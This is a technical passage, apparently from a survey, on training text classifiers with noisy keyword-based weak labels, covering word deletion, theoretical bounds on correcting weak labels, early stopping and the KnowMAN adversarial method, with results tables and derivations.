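Suppose we delete each word with probability *p*. A document contains *n*ₛ seed words and *n*꜀ other words that indicate its class. For the shortened document to be useful, all the seed words must go and at least one of the others must stay. The chance of losing every seed word is *p*^*n*ₛ, and the chance of keeping at least one other class word is 1 − *p*^*n*꜀. The probability of a useful document is therefore

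*r* = *p*^*n*ₛ × (1 − *p*^*n*꜀).

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p*^*n*꜀ = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*꜀), so the best deletion rate is

*p*\* = (*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*꜀))^(1/*n*꜀).

For the AGNews articles, Dong and colleagues assume one seed word and estimate 27 class words. The best deletion rate is then (1/28)^(1/27), or about 0.88. At that rate, about three of the 27 class words remain on average, and 85% of the documents are useful in the sense above.

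Deleting fewer words is much less effective. With 27 class words, some almost certainly survive even if we delete half of the text, so *r* is close to *p*. Deleting 15% of the words makes only 15% of documents useful. Deleting too much also reduces the share of useful documents, which falls to 41% at a rate of 98%. The best rate is higher for longer texts. It is nearly 99% for the New York Times articles, which have an estimated 462 class words, and about 82% for short film reviews with 13 class words.

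The estimate of 27 is high because it counts every word in the article except very common ones such as "the". If only five of those words indicated the topic, a deletion rate of 0.88 would produce useful documents 41% of the time. In the experiments, though, accuracy rose with the deletion rate, peaked at a rate of about 0.9 or higher, and then fell. The peak came at lower rates for shorter texts, as the formula predicts.

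In one of the newsgroup examples, random deletion removes "circuit" from the post about the circuit judge but leaves "judge", "abortion" and "speech". The post is still labeled "science", but few posts with that label would contain these words, so a classifier can use them as evidence that the label is wrong.

### Results on six datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these methods on news articles, newsgroup posts and film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. They used the 20News and NYT datasets twice each, once with broad topics and once with finer ones. Every method that selects labels kept half of them. The classifier then went through five rounds of *self-training*, starting from the selected documents. In each round, it labeled further documents and trained on those it labeled with the highest confidence. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each document has one class.

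| Dataset | Wrong weak labels | All labels | Ordinary confidence | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 16% | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20News, 5 topics | 13% | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| NYT, 5 topics | 11% | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20News, 17 topics | 26% | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| NYT, 26 topics | 32% | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |
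| Film reviews | 28% | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 |

Selecting labels by ordinary confidence did worse than no selection on four of the six datasets, and scored 27 points lower on the finer NYT topics. With seed deletion, the same selection procedure beat training on all labels by an average of 4.0 points. With random deletion, the gain was 5.3 points, about half the gain a perfect selection would have given.

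Seed deletion did not help on the film reviews. The difference was only one point, less than the variation between runs. Random deletion gained 2.2 points, but its scores on this dataset had a standard deviation of 4.3, so that gain may also be due to chance.

Deleting words at random removes some seed words, but it also gives the classifier harder and more varied training examples, which can prevent ordinary overfitting. To separate the two effects, Dong and colleagues ran random deletion on both versions of 20News but always kept the seed words. Accuracy was much lower than with normal random deletion, even though the two methods' training documents differ by only a word or two each. Deleting all the seed words first and then other words at random gave only slightly higher accuracy than normal random deletion. Removing the seed words therefore matters a lot, though the added variety probably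 explains why random deletion sometimes beats deleting only the seed words.

Random deletion worked better than standard ways to limit overfitting, including early stopping and most forms of *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The only form of dropout that came close switches off a word's whole representation, which is almost the same as deleting the word.

Two related methods also worked well without knowledge of the seed words. One replaces random words with BERT's predictions and averaged 83.7 across the six datasets, compared with 82.8 for random deletion. The other paraphrases the document and averaged 82.2. On the film reviews they scored 76.7 and 75.4, the best results of any realistic method, perhaps because replacing a word leaves more to learn from in a short review than deleting it does. But Dong and colleagues tuned both methods' settings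 for the best result, so the comparison slightly favors these methods.

The paper's title is somewhat optimistic in describing its results as state-of-the-art. The paper compares deletion with five systems that are more elaborate, whose scores it takes from earlier papers. At least one of them has a higher micro-F1 than either form of deletion on four of the five datasets compared. ClassKG, which builds a graph of related keywords, scores 92 on the finer NYT topics, where random deletion scores 84.6. But the deletion methods are much simpler, and their results are close enough to suggest that many of the gains from elaborate systems came from undoing a bias that a few lines of code can reduce.

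### Traces that deletion leaves behind

Deleting a labeling function's trigger doesn't remove all of its signal, because whatever tends to occur with the trigger also helps predict the label. If people mostly wrote "incredible" about action films, "explosions" would still predict the positive label after "incredible" was deleted.

*Experimenting with Distant Supervision for Emotion Classification* (Purver and Battersby, 2012), an early study of emotion in tweets, suggests how large this effect can be. Purver and Battersby labeled tweets with six emotions in two ways, by emoticons such as ":-(" and by hashtags such as "#sad". Before training, they removed the marker that had supplied each label. Each classifier had to separate tweets with one emotion from an equal number with others, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

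Accuracy averaged 77% across the emotions when the training and test labels came from the same kind of marker, and 61% when they came from different kinds. The classifiers had evidently learned a good deal about how people write when they use a particular marker, even though their input never included the marker itself.

Some of this drop also occurs because the markers don't always mean the same thing. People used "#surprise" both to express their own surprise and to announce a surprise to their followers, and accuracy on surprise fell to around chance. For happiness, sadness and anger, where the two kinds of marker agree better, accuracy was still only 63% to 68%.

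*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found similar traces in medical test cases written after doctors knew the patient's diagnosis. Language models scored 11 to 20 points higher at diagnosing these cases than versions limited to what was known when the patient arrived. Deleting the names of diagnoses, alone or with four other groups of words, did not reduce this advantage, so the traces were evidently spread across the rest of the text.

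The same paper reports that replacing sensitive words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, as many researchers do, can make the hidden information easier to guess. The replacement was meant to make the diagnosis in the case summaries harder to guess, but it raised the accuracy of a simple text classifier from 49.1% to 52.5%. With deletion, accuracy was 49.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often each text had named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases. Using placeholders for labeling-function keywords would be worse still. If "incredible" and "horrible" had separate placeholders, the classifier could use them just as it had used the words.

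Another approach is to mask keywords while a model learns the language of its documents, before it sees any labels. *The Efficiency of Pre-training with Objective Masking in Pseudo Labeling* (2025) reports that this teaches a classifier the contexts in which keywords appear. Its evidence for this is a set of examples that the model trained this way classified correctly and two comparison models did not. Such examples can illustrate the effect but can't show how common it is.

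### When the keyword is the best evidence

März and colleagues object that deleting a labeling function's signals could make predictions considerably worse, because people build labeling functions from the most typical and reliable signals they can think of. In the running example, "incredible" predicts the correct label 90% of the time, and a review consisting only of "Incredible!" would be empty after deletion. The researchers therefore weaken the signal inside the network instead of removing it from the text.

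How much accuracy is lost by deleting the keywords depends on their coverage. Suppose the rest of a review indicates the right class 80% of the time, independently of the keywords. A classifier that ignores the keywords then gets 800 of the 1,000 reviews right, while the two-word classifier gets 570. The best possible combination follows "incredible" when it appears and the rest of the text otherwise, which gets 810 right. Deletion therefore loses 10 correct predictions compared with the best combination, but gains 230 compared with the two-word classifier.

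But if the same two rules covered 88% of the reviews, as the IMDb functions in WRENCH do, the two-word classifier would be right on 85% of the covered reviews and half of the rest, or 80.8% overall, slightly better than the classifier that ignores the keywords. So März and colleagues are partly right, especially where labeling functions cover nearly everything and the remaining text is weak evidence.

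The results from Dong and colleagues are consistent with this, with large gains on long news articles and none from seed deletion on short film reviews. But they don't fully answer the objection, because Dong and colleagues delete words only to train the classifier that selects labels. Even that classifier did slightly better when it scored the original documents, with the seed words included. The experiments show that deletion helps find wrong labels, but they don't establish whether the end model should do without the keywords.

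Research on mental-health posts suggests how heavily classifiers can depend on a few words. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) used Reddit posts labeled by the forum in which they appeared. "Anxiety" or a variant of it occurs in 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum. When they deleted the names of conditions from the test posts, the fall in F1 for anxiety ranged from 8.6 points for a leading commercial model that had no training on these labels to 25.4 points for a small language model fine-tuned on them. The small model depended on the names even more than a simple word-count classifier did. *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of Chinese posts, shows a similar pattern. Most of the fall in accuracy came from masking the names of disorders, and the fall was about twice as large on posts that named them more often.

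These figures probably overstate what a classifier would lose if it had trained without the names. A model that has learned to rely on a word may do badly when that word is removed, even if it could have learned to classify the text without it. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), masking the names of conditions lowered the average F1 across classes from 0.845 to 0.753. The same system scored 0.792 on posts that never named a condition. The two lower scores come from different sets of posts, but the gap between them suggests that the masking itself caused some of the drop.

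A classifier may also be able to learn from other words when the keyword is left in. Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers (2012), in *Learning for Microblogs with Distant Supervision*, trained a classifier to recognise political tweets, using tweets that contained "Obama" as positive examples and random other tweets as negative ones. They don't mention deleting the name. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.90 on hand-labeled tweets, while a search for "Obama" reached 0.39. They used Naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight from its own frequency in the two classes. "Congress" can therefore gain weight even if "Obama" separates the training classes perfectly, whereas in logistic regression a perfect keyword can prevent this.

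However, the F1 of 0.90 is lower than the 0.92 a classifier would get by calling every tweet political, since 1,691 of the 2,000 test tweets were political. On a random sample of tweets, few of them political, the "Obama" classifier scored below the keyword search. It found political tweets that didn't contain the name, but it also labeled far too many nonpolitical tweets as political.

### Rules with no word to delete

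Deleting words works for labeling functions that match keywords or fixed phrases, but many labeling functions use other features of the text. The ten YouTube functions include one that votes based on the comment's length and two that use TextBlob's sentiment scores. *Cheap Learning* (2024) gives similar examples, such as a rule that labels a text as an attack if it exceeds a certain length and another that votes negative when a sentiment score falls below −0.25.

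None of these has a trigger word. Deleting a few words barely changes the length of a text, and even deleting 88% of the words at random leaves long texts longer than short ones. A sentiment score can depend on any opinion word in the text, so deleting every word that contributed to it would also remove most of the evidence about sentiment.

Database rules are a partial exception, because masking the names hides the trigger. But the well-known couples in DBpedia may appear in a particular kind of article, such as one about film premieres, and the classifier could still identify them from the rest of the sentence.

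Dong and colleagues found that random deletion brought no significant improvement with X-Class. X-Class uses a pretrained language model to represent documents and class names as lists of numbers, and labels each document by its similarity to the class names. Their explanation is that these labels don't come from matching seed words. The formula for random deletion relies on a document having one or two trigger words and many other useful words. When a label depends a little on every word, deletion removes the trigger and the useful evidence at the same rate.

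## When a classifier does better than its labels

Some classifiers outperform their labeling functions even when the trigger words stay in the text. In the YouTube tutorial, for example, the end model was more accurate than the label model that supplied its training labels. Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In *pseudolabel correction*, the end model is more accurate than its weak labels on the examples they cover. In the film review example, that would mean fewer than 30 errors on the 200 covered reviews. In *coverage expansion*, the end model performs well on examples that no labeling function covers, which would mean clearly more than 400 correct answers on the other 800 reviews.

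### Why an earlier guarantee falls short

In their paper on the triplet method, Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the end model's error. The limit is the sum of the end model's disagreement with the weak labels and the average distance between the label model's probabilities and the true ones. That distance doesn't depend on the end model.

Lang and colleagues work out the distance for a keyword rule like the one in the running example. They assume that the classes are balanced, that the rule covers both equally, and that its labels have the same error rate *a* in each. A label model that has learned this rate exactly gives every weak label a probability of 1 − *a* of being correct. But the text of a review settles its class, so the true probability is always 1 or 0. Adding up the gaps for the two classes gives these distances:

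- review with a correct weak label: |1 − (1 − *a*)| + |0 − *a*| = 2*a*
- review with a wrong weak label: |0 − (1 − *a*)| + |1 − *a*| = 2(1 − *a*)
- review with no weak label: |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1

A share 1 − *a* of the covered reviews have correct labels and a share *a* have wrong ones, so the average distance on covered reviews is

(1 − *a*) × 2*a* + *a* × 2(1 − *a*) = 4*a*(1 − *a*).

This is larger than *a* whenever *a* is below 3/4. If 15% of the weak labels are wrong, the limit on the error for covered reviews is at least 51%, which is worse than guessing. For uncovered reviews it is 100%. With 20% coverage, the best possible guarantee is that the end model gets no more than about 90% of all reviews wrong. This guarantee is valid, but it can't explain why a classifier would ever beat its labels.

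### Paraphrases as neighbors

Lang and colleagues instead propose bounds that depend on how the classifier treats similar examples. In one of their examples, a negative review that calls watching a film "an incredible burden" gets a positive weak label, while a paraphrase with "a horrible burden" gets a negative one. A classifier that predicts the same class for both versions must disagree with one of the two labels.

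Suppose the 110 covered positive reviews in the running example form ten groups of paraphrases, each with nine reviews that contain "incredible" and two that contain "horrible". A classifier that gives every review in a group the same answer contradicts two labels per group if it answers "positive" and nine if it answers "negative". It therefore reaches its lowest training error by answering "positive", which is correct for all eleven reviews. Correcting the two wrong labels still adds to the training error, but copying them would add more because the classifier would have to answer "negative" for the whole group.

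The theory needs three definitions to make this precise.

The *neighborhood* of an example *x*, written N(*x*), is a set of examples similar to it, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. If *x*′ is in N(*x*), then *x* must also be in N(*x*′).

A classifier *f* is *robust* at *x* if it gives every neighbor of *x* the same class as *x* itself. In symbols, the chance that a random neighbor gets a different class is

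*r*(*f*, *x*) = P(*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *x*′ ∈ N(*x*)),

and *f* is robust at *x* when *r*(*f*, *x*) = 0.

*Expansion* means that any large group of examples of one kind has many neighbors of another kind. Let A and B be two sets of examples, and let N(U) contain all neighbors of the examples in U. Then B expands to A with factor *c* if

P(N(U) | A) > *c* × P(U | B)

for every relevant subset U that makes up more than a share *q* of B. With *c* = 0.8, for instance, the paraphrases of any half of B make up more than 40% of A. The relevant subsets are those that a classifier of the chosen type could produce, such as the reviews in B that it gets right and at which it is robust. Requiring every subset to expand would be much more demanding.

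### The two theorems

Both theorems treat each true class separately. Among the positive reviews, for example, let G be the covered reviews with a correct weak label, W the covered reviews with a wrong one, and T the uncovered reviews. The other quantities are:

- *a*, the share of covered reviews whose weak label is wrong, which must be below ½
- *d*, the share of covered reviews on which the classifier disagrees with the weak label
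- *r*ₛ and *r*ₜ, the shares of covered and uncovered reviews at which the classifier is not robust
- *e*ₛ and *e*ₜ, the classifier's true error on covered and uncovered reviews

With two classes, a classifier that corrects a share *k* of the wrong labels has a true error of

*e*ₛ = *d* + *a*(1 − 2*k*),

because every correction adds to the disagreement and removes a true error. Expansion puts a lower limit on *k*. Suppose the classifier is robust and gets at least three quarters of G right. If G expands to W with factor *c*, the paraphrases of those reviews make up more than 3*c*/4 of W. The classifier gives them the same answer, and they have the same true class, so it gets them right as well. Therefore *k* is at least 3*c*/4, which leads to the theorem on pseudolabel correction:

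*e*ₛ ≤ *d* + *a*(1 − 3*c*/2) + [2*a* / (1 − 2*a*)] × *r*ₛ.

The last term allows for reviews at which the classifier is not robust. The theorem also requires that the threshold *q* be below ¾(1 − 2*a*) and that the classifier disagree with the weak label or fail to be robust on at most (1 − *a* + 3*ca*)/4 of the covered reviews. For a fully robust classifier, the limit on disagreement guarantees the three quarters.

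Without expansion, a robust classifier's error could be as high as *d* + *a*, or 30% if both are 15%. With an expansion factor of 0.9, the limit falls to just under 10%, so the classifier must be more accurate than its labels. A classifier that reads only the two keywords doesn't contradict this, because its answer changes when a paraphrase swaps one keyword for the other, which makes *r*ₛ large.

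The theorem on coverage expansion rests on similar reasoning. If a robust classifier gets an uncovered review wrong, it also gets the covered paraphrases wrong, and there it contradicts the correct labels in G. When it gets an uncovered review right, it contradicts the wrong labels of any paraphrases in W. If T expands to both G and W with factor *c*, then

*d* ≥ *c* × [*e*ₜ(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*ₜ)*a*].

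Solving for *e*ₜ gives the main term of the theorem:

*e*ₜ ≤ max(*q*, (*d* − *ca*) / (*c*(1 − 2*a*))) + [1 + *a* / (1 − 2*a*)] × *r*ₜ.

The condition is that *d* + *r*ₜ is below *c*(1 − *q* − *a*), which includes *q* because sets of errors smaller than *q* need not expand. Suppose 15% of the weak labels are wrong, the classifier disagrees with 22% of all the weak labels, *c* is 1, *q* is negligible and the classifier is robust. Its error on uncovered reviews is then at most 0.07/0.70, or 10%, even though it trained on none of them.

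Robustness to every paraphrase is a demanding requirement for a neural network, so Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems that tolerate some inconsistency. For example, if a classifier changes its answer on 2% of paraphrases on average, at most 20% of reviews can have a different answer on more than 10% of their paraphrases. The theorems still hold with the remaining 80% or more treated as robust, provided that expansion doesn't depend on a few rare paraphrases.

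A similar theorem from 2020 would need the labeling functions to cover at least two thirds of the examples, and the WRENCH functions for SMS and Spouse cover less than that. The new theorems require no minimum coverage. They also include, as a special case, a classic 1998 result in which the labels depend on one part of the input, the classifier uses another part, and the two parts are independent once the class is known. The X-ray task in the Snorkel paper roughly fits this case, since the labels came from the written reports and the classifier received only the images.

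### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorems on the IMDb reviews with almost the same rule as in the running example. A review gets a positive label if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", a negative label if "horrible" occurs more often, and no label otherwise. The rule covers only 6% of reviews. The end model was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

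| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion from G to W | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with the weak labels, worst run | 12% | 29% |
| Covered reviews: bound on the error | 5% | 37% |
| Covered reviews: actual error, worst run | 4% | 35% |
| Covered reviews: actual error, mean | 4.5% | 30.9% |
| Uncovered reviews: bound on the error | 37% | 33% |
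| Uncovered reviews: actual error, worst run | 16% | 29% |
| Uncovered reviews: actual error, mean | 14.2% | 25.1% |

The figures come from five training runs. For covered negative reviews, the worst run's error is lower than the mean error, so those two figures apparently come from different sets of runs. The bounds use slightly tighter versions of the theorems; the simpler formula above would give 9% instead of 5% for covered negative reviews.

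The theory correctly predicts correction on the negative reviews, where the bound is below the weak labels' error rate and the classifier's error was less than half that rate. On the positive reviews the bound is above 33%, so it doesn't guarantee any correction, and in the worst run there was none. The mean error was still about 2 points lower than that of the weak labels, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. A high bound means only that the theorem can't guarantee success, not that the classifier will fail.

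Coverage expansion mattered far more, because 94% of the reviews had no weak label. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same type of classifier trained on gold labels. A linear classifier that used word counts instead of SentenceBERT matched the rule's accuracy exactly on covered reviews and classified every uncovered review as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. Trained on gold labels, the word-count classifier reached 84.9%. The comparison between the two weakly supervised classifiers is probably stronger evidence than the bounds, since only the representation of the text changed.

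Lang and colleagues took several shortcuts to measure expansion. They generated paraphrases with a language model that they blocked from using either keyword, then had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the opposite keyword. They used a classifier trained on gold labels to check that the paraphrase kept its class. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so they trained five classifiers on random subsets of the data and took the lowest expansion among the resulting sets, though the true minimum could be lower. But they found only one paraphrase of each kind per review, which tends to make the estimates too low.

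They also left out the terms for reviews on which the classifier is not robust. This may not matter much for covered negative reviews, because the bound would stay below 11% unless such reviews made up more than about a quarter of the total. It matters a lot for uncovered negative reviews, because the measured expansion from T to G was only 0.16, and at that value the theorem stops applying if the classifier is non-robust on more than about 2% of reviews. The test was also limited to one dataset, one pair of keywords and one pretrained representation, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Computing the bounds requires gold labels, so they are more useful for explaining a result than for predicting it.

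Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training…*, did measure robustness when they applied the first theorem to images of cell nuclei. Their weak labels came from an existing image model instead of labeling functions, and 19% were wrong. The new model's error was 16%, so it corrected some of the wrong labels. The theorem's upper bound on that error was 32%, which Bai and colleagues describe as reasonably close. Because the bound is well above 19%, the theorem did not predict that the model would improve on its labels.

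### Which errors a classifier inherits

A simpler setting allows an exact answer instead of a bound. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear models that predict a number and minimise squared error. They split the error of the weak labels into a part that the model's features can represent, with mean square *E*₁, and a part that they can't, with mean square *E*₂. If the model projects the weak labels onto what its features can represent, then

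error of the weak labels = *E*₁ + *E*₂

error of the model = *E*₁ + *A*,

where *A* is the error the model would have with gold labels. The model therefore beats its labels exactly when *E*₂ is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, two sets of weak labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the model's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

This fits the IMDb result. A classifier based on word counts can represent the rule "contains 'incredible'" perfectly, so it can reproduce every error the rule makes. The rule is harder to represent with SentenceBERT's features. Choosing labeling functions by accuracy alone may therefore be a mistake, because a less accurate function can be more useful if the classifier can't easily reproduce its errors.

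Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine whether a model will beat its labels. They construct two cases with the same inputs and weak labels but different true values. Training on the weak labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one case and raises it by 1 in the other.

There are several other theories of weak-to-strong generalization, the usual name for a model outperforming a weaker source of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) characterises the gain by how much the model disagrees with its labels. In the formulas above, this holds if *A* is zero, since *E*₂ is then both the disagreement and the gain. It isn't a general rule for classifiers, since in the IMDb test disagreement reached 29% on the positive reviews, while the average gain was about 2 points.

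Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider data in which a misleading cue goes with one class in all but a minority of examples. They find that the gain shrinks as the minority's share of the weakly labeled data moves away from its share of the data used to train the source of the labels. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), strict filtering of weak labels can cause a similar problem by making covered and uncovered examples less alike, which undermines the assumptions behind the coverage theorem.

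### What pretraining contributes

SentenceBERT's features come from pretraining on large amounts of text, which may be why a classifier can't easily use them to copy a keyword rule. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of pretraining more directly by training three versions of RoBERTa on weak labels from WRENCH. One version had been pretrained on 1 million words, another on 10 million, and the original model on 100 billion.

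During training, the researchers compared each model's predictions on the test set with the gold labels and the weak labels. As in the film review example, a better match with the gold labels suggests the model has learned the class, and a better match with the weak labels suggests it has learned the keywords.

The models with little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the gold labels and struggled to beat the weak labels at any point. Early in training, the original RoBERTa's predictions matched the gold labels better, even though it had trained only on weak ones. With further training, it moved toward the weak labels and lost this advantage.

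The 1-million-word model is also smaller than the other two, which could partly explain its poor result. But the 10-million-word model has the same architecture as the original, so pretraining probably caused the difference between those two. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining biases a model toward general patterns in language over superficial rules. The curves are consistent with this, although they don't show which features the models used. This bias might also explain why multilingual BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar speeds in the Hausa news experiment, since it had probably seen very little Hausa.

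### Stopping in time

*Early stopping* is meant to save the model as it was in this early phase. Practitioners usually set aside some labeled examples as a validation set, test the model on them at regular intervals, and end training when the score stops improving. They use the version with the best score as the end model.

The procedure works only if the score falls when the model starts to copy the labeling functions. Suppose that at an early check, a model corrects 20 of the 30 wrong labels on the covered film reviews and contradicts 8 of the 170 correct ones. Later it corrects only 2 of the wrong labels and contradicts 1 of the correct ones.

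| | Matches gold labels | Matches weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early check | 91% | 86% |
| Later check | 85.5% | 98.5% |

Validation on gold labels would select the early version of the model, and validation on weak labels would select the later one. Training loss would also select the later version, because it keeps falling as the model copies the rule.

Zhu and colleagues ran five training methods on eight WRENCH datasets, using a validation set to choose the stopping time and other settings. With gold validation labels, all five methods beat the weak labels. With weak validation labels, they barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. Zhu and colleagues note that a known error rate could help instead. If 15% of the labels were known to be wrong, one could stop training when the model's predictions matched about 85% of the labels, though the other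 15% might not be the wrong ones.

Lang and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training, and their classifier still performed well on IMDb. This is probably because they trained only a linear layer on fixed SentenceBERT features, and that layer could not have fit all the weak labels even with longer training. A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa can copy the labeling rule much more easily, so the stopping time matters more.

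Recent theoretical work also finds that too much training can undo the gain, though mostly for labels produced by another trained model. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse simple two-layer networks and find that the gain can be large, small or absent depending on when training stops. In the best case, the new model's error scales as the square of the error in its labels, so reducing the label error by a factor of ten reduces the model's error by a factor of about a hundred.

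The number of weak labels can play a similar role. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear regression without early stopping. In their setting, the new model outperforms the source of its labels only if it trains on an intermediate number of labels. It learns too little if there are fewer and inherits the source's noise if there are more.

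Even stopping training at the right time may leave some of the bias in place. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models brief training on weak labels as a mixture of the pretrained model's predictions and what the labels add. Both are biased, and their biases generally don't cancel, so the error may not approach zero, no matter how much data there is.

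## Hiding or separating labeling-function information in the network

Early stopping limits how long a classifier trains on its weak labels without changing what it can learn from them. Two related methods change the network instead, without editing the text or correcting the labels. KnowMAN, which März and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network to hide which labeling function produced each label. SepLL, which Stephan and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps that information but moves it into a separate branch.

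### Training against a discriminator

KnowMAN has three parts:

- a *feature extractor*, which turns a text into a list of numbers, the representation *Z*
- a *classifier*, which predicts the weak label from *Z*
- a *discriminator*, which predicts from *Z* which labeling function produced that label

If the discriminator can predict which keyword a review contains, *Z* still has information about the labeling functions. März and colleagues therefore train the extractor to make the classifier's task easier and the discriminator's task harder. The idea comes from *domain adaptation*. To make a classifier trained on book reviews work on film reviews, for example, researchers look for features that have the same distribution in both. KnowMAN treats each labeling function as a domain.

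For an example *i* with representation *Zᵢ*, weak label *yᵢ* and labeling function *lᵢ*, the three losses are

*J*_C = −Σ ln P(*yᵢ* | *Zᵢ*) for the classifier,

*J*_D = −Σ ln P(*lᵢ* | *Zᵢ*) for the discriminator, and

*J*_F = *J*_C − λ*J*_D for the extractor.

Training alternates between updating the discriminator to lower *J*_D, with the extractor and classifier fixed, and updating the extractor and classifier, with the discriminator fixed. In the second step, the discriminator's gradient reaches the extractor with its sign reversed, so it pushes the extractor toward features that hinder the discriminator.

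Suppose one of the numbers in *Z* is large for reviews with "incredible" and small for all others. The discriminator learns to use it. The reversed gradient then pushes the extractor to make this number more similar across reviews, while the classifier's gradient pushes the other way, because the number also helps predict a positive label. The weight λ sets the balance between the two gradients, and when λ is zero, the discriminator has no effect on the extractor. März and colleagues hope that a suitable λ will make the extractor rely on evidence shared by all the functions for a class.

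### Results on three datasets

KnowMAN was tested on YouTube comments, the Spouse data and the version of IMDb with about 6,800 keyword functions. The extractor was a small network that received either TF-IDF features (word counts that give less weight to common words) or the output of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT's parameters were kept fixed in KnowMAN.

| Input | Method | YouTube (accuracy) | Spouse (F1) | IMDb (accuracy) |
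|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 87 | 20 | 65 |
| TF-IDF | Snorkel labels | 81 | 28 | 50 |
| TF-IDF | KnowMAN without discriminator | 91 | 21 | 75 |
| TF-IDF | KnowMAN | 94 | 35 | 77 |
| DistilBERT | Used directly as classifier | 87 | 17 | 67 |
| DistilBERT | Plain fine-tuning | 92 | 24 | 70 |
| DistilBERT | Snorkel labels | 88 | 23 | 49 |
| DistilBERT | KnowMAN without discriminator | 86 | 29 | 74 |
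| DistilBERT | KnowMAN | 90 | 39 | 76 |

KnowMAN scores best for each kind of input, except on YouTube, where plain fine-tuning beats it by two points. The most informative baseline is the same network without the discriminator, since every other baseline also differs in its layers or labels. Adding the discriminator to that network raises the score by 3 or 4 points on YouTube, 10 to 14 on Spouse and 2 on IMDb. With TF-IDF features, KnowMAN beats logistic regression on IMDb by 12 points, but 10 of those come from the extra layers.

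Some of these comparisons are weak. The largest gaps in the table are with Snorkel on IMDb, where Snorkel ran out of memory because of the number of functions and its scores are at chance level. On Spouse, März and colleagues report a precision of 16% and a recall of 72% for KnowMAN with TF-IDF, which give an F1 of 26, not the 35 in the table. The DistilBERT result of 39 doesn't have this inconsistency. One of the three TF-IDF figures must be wrong, and if it is the F1, KnowMAN with TF-IDF does slightly worse than Snorkel's labels on Spouse.

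On YouTube, KnowMAN scores two points lower than fine-tuning, but the test set contains only 250 comments, so the difference is about five comments. None of the differences on YouTube was statistically significant. The Snorkel tutorial's logistic regression had already reached 94.4% on this dataset, the same as KnowMAN's best version.

The YouTube data had no validation set, so März and colleagues took their settings, including λ = 2, from an earlier paper on classifying text from several domains. They also evaluated each model during training and saved the best version, but they don't say which data they used to choose it on YouTube. Choosing on the test set would inflate the score, and choosing on weak labels would favor versions that copy the labeling functions. They used validation sets for Spouse and IMDb.

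### Hiding the function also hides the label

KnowMAN's loss contains a conflict. Suppose each labeling function votes for only one class and each example is credited to one function. If the "incredible" function labeled a review, the review's weak label is positive. A representation that completely hides which function labeled an example must therefore also hide the weak label, which the classifier needs.

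To see how this affects training, write H(Y|Z) for the average loss of the best possible classifier that predicts the weak label Y from Z alone. This is the *conditional entropy* of Y given Z. It is zero when Z determines Y, and it grows as Z becomes less informative. H(LF|Z) is the same quantity for the labeling function. Because the function determines the label, predicting the function amounts to predicting the label and then picking the right function among those that vote for it:

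H(LF|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(LF|Y,Z).

If the classifier and discriminator are both ideal, their average losses are H(Y|Z) and H(LF|Z). The extractor's loss is then

H(Y|Z) − λH(LF|Z) = (1 − λ)H(Y|Z) − λH(LF|Y,Z).

The last term trains the extractor to hide differences between functions that vote for the same class, which is KnowMAN's purpose. But the sign of the other term depends on λ. When λ is below 1, that term trains the extractor to keep the weak label in Z. When λ is exactly 1, it has no effect. When λ is above 1, it trains the extractor to hide the label, which works against the classifier.

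We can put numbers on this by adding two keywords to the running example. Suppose "incredible" and "brilliant" each supply 50 of the 100 positive labels, "horrible" and "tedious" each supply 50 of the 100 negative ones, and the two functions for each class are equally accurate. The error rates stay as before. Here is the extractor's loss for four possible representations:

| What Z reveals | H(Y\|Z) | H(LF\|Y,Z) | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 2 |
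|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which keyword occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weak label | 0 | 0.69 | −0.35 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Only the true class | 0.42 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.69 | −1.80 |
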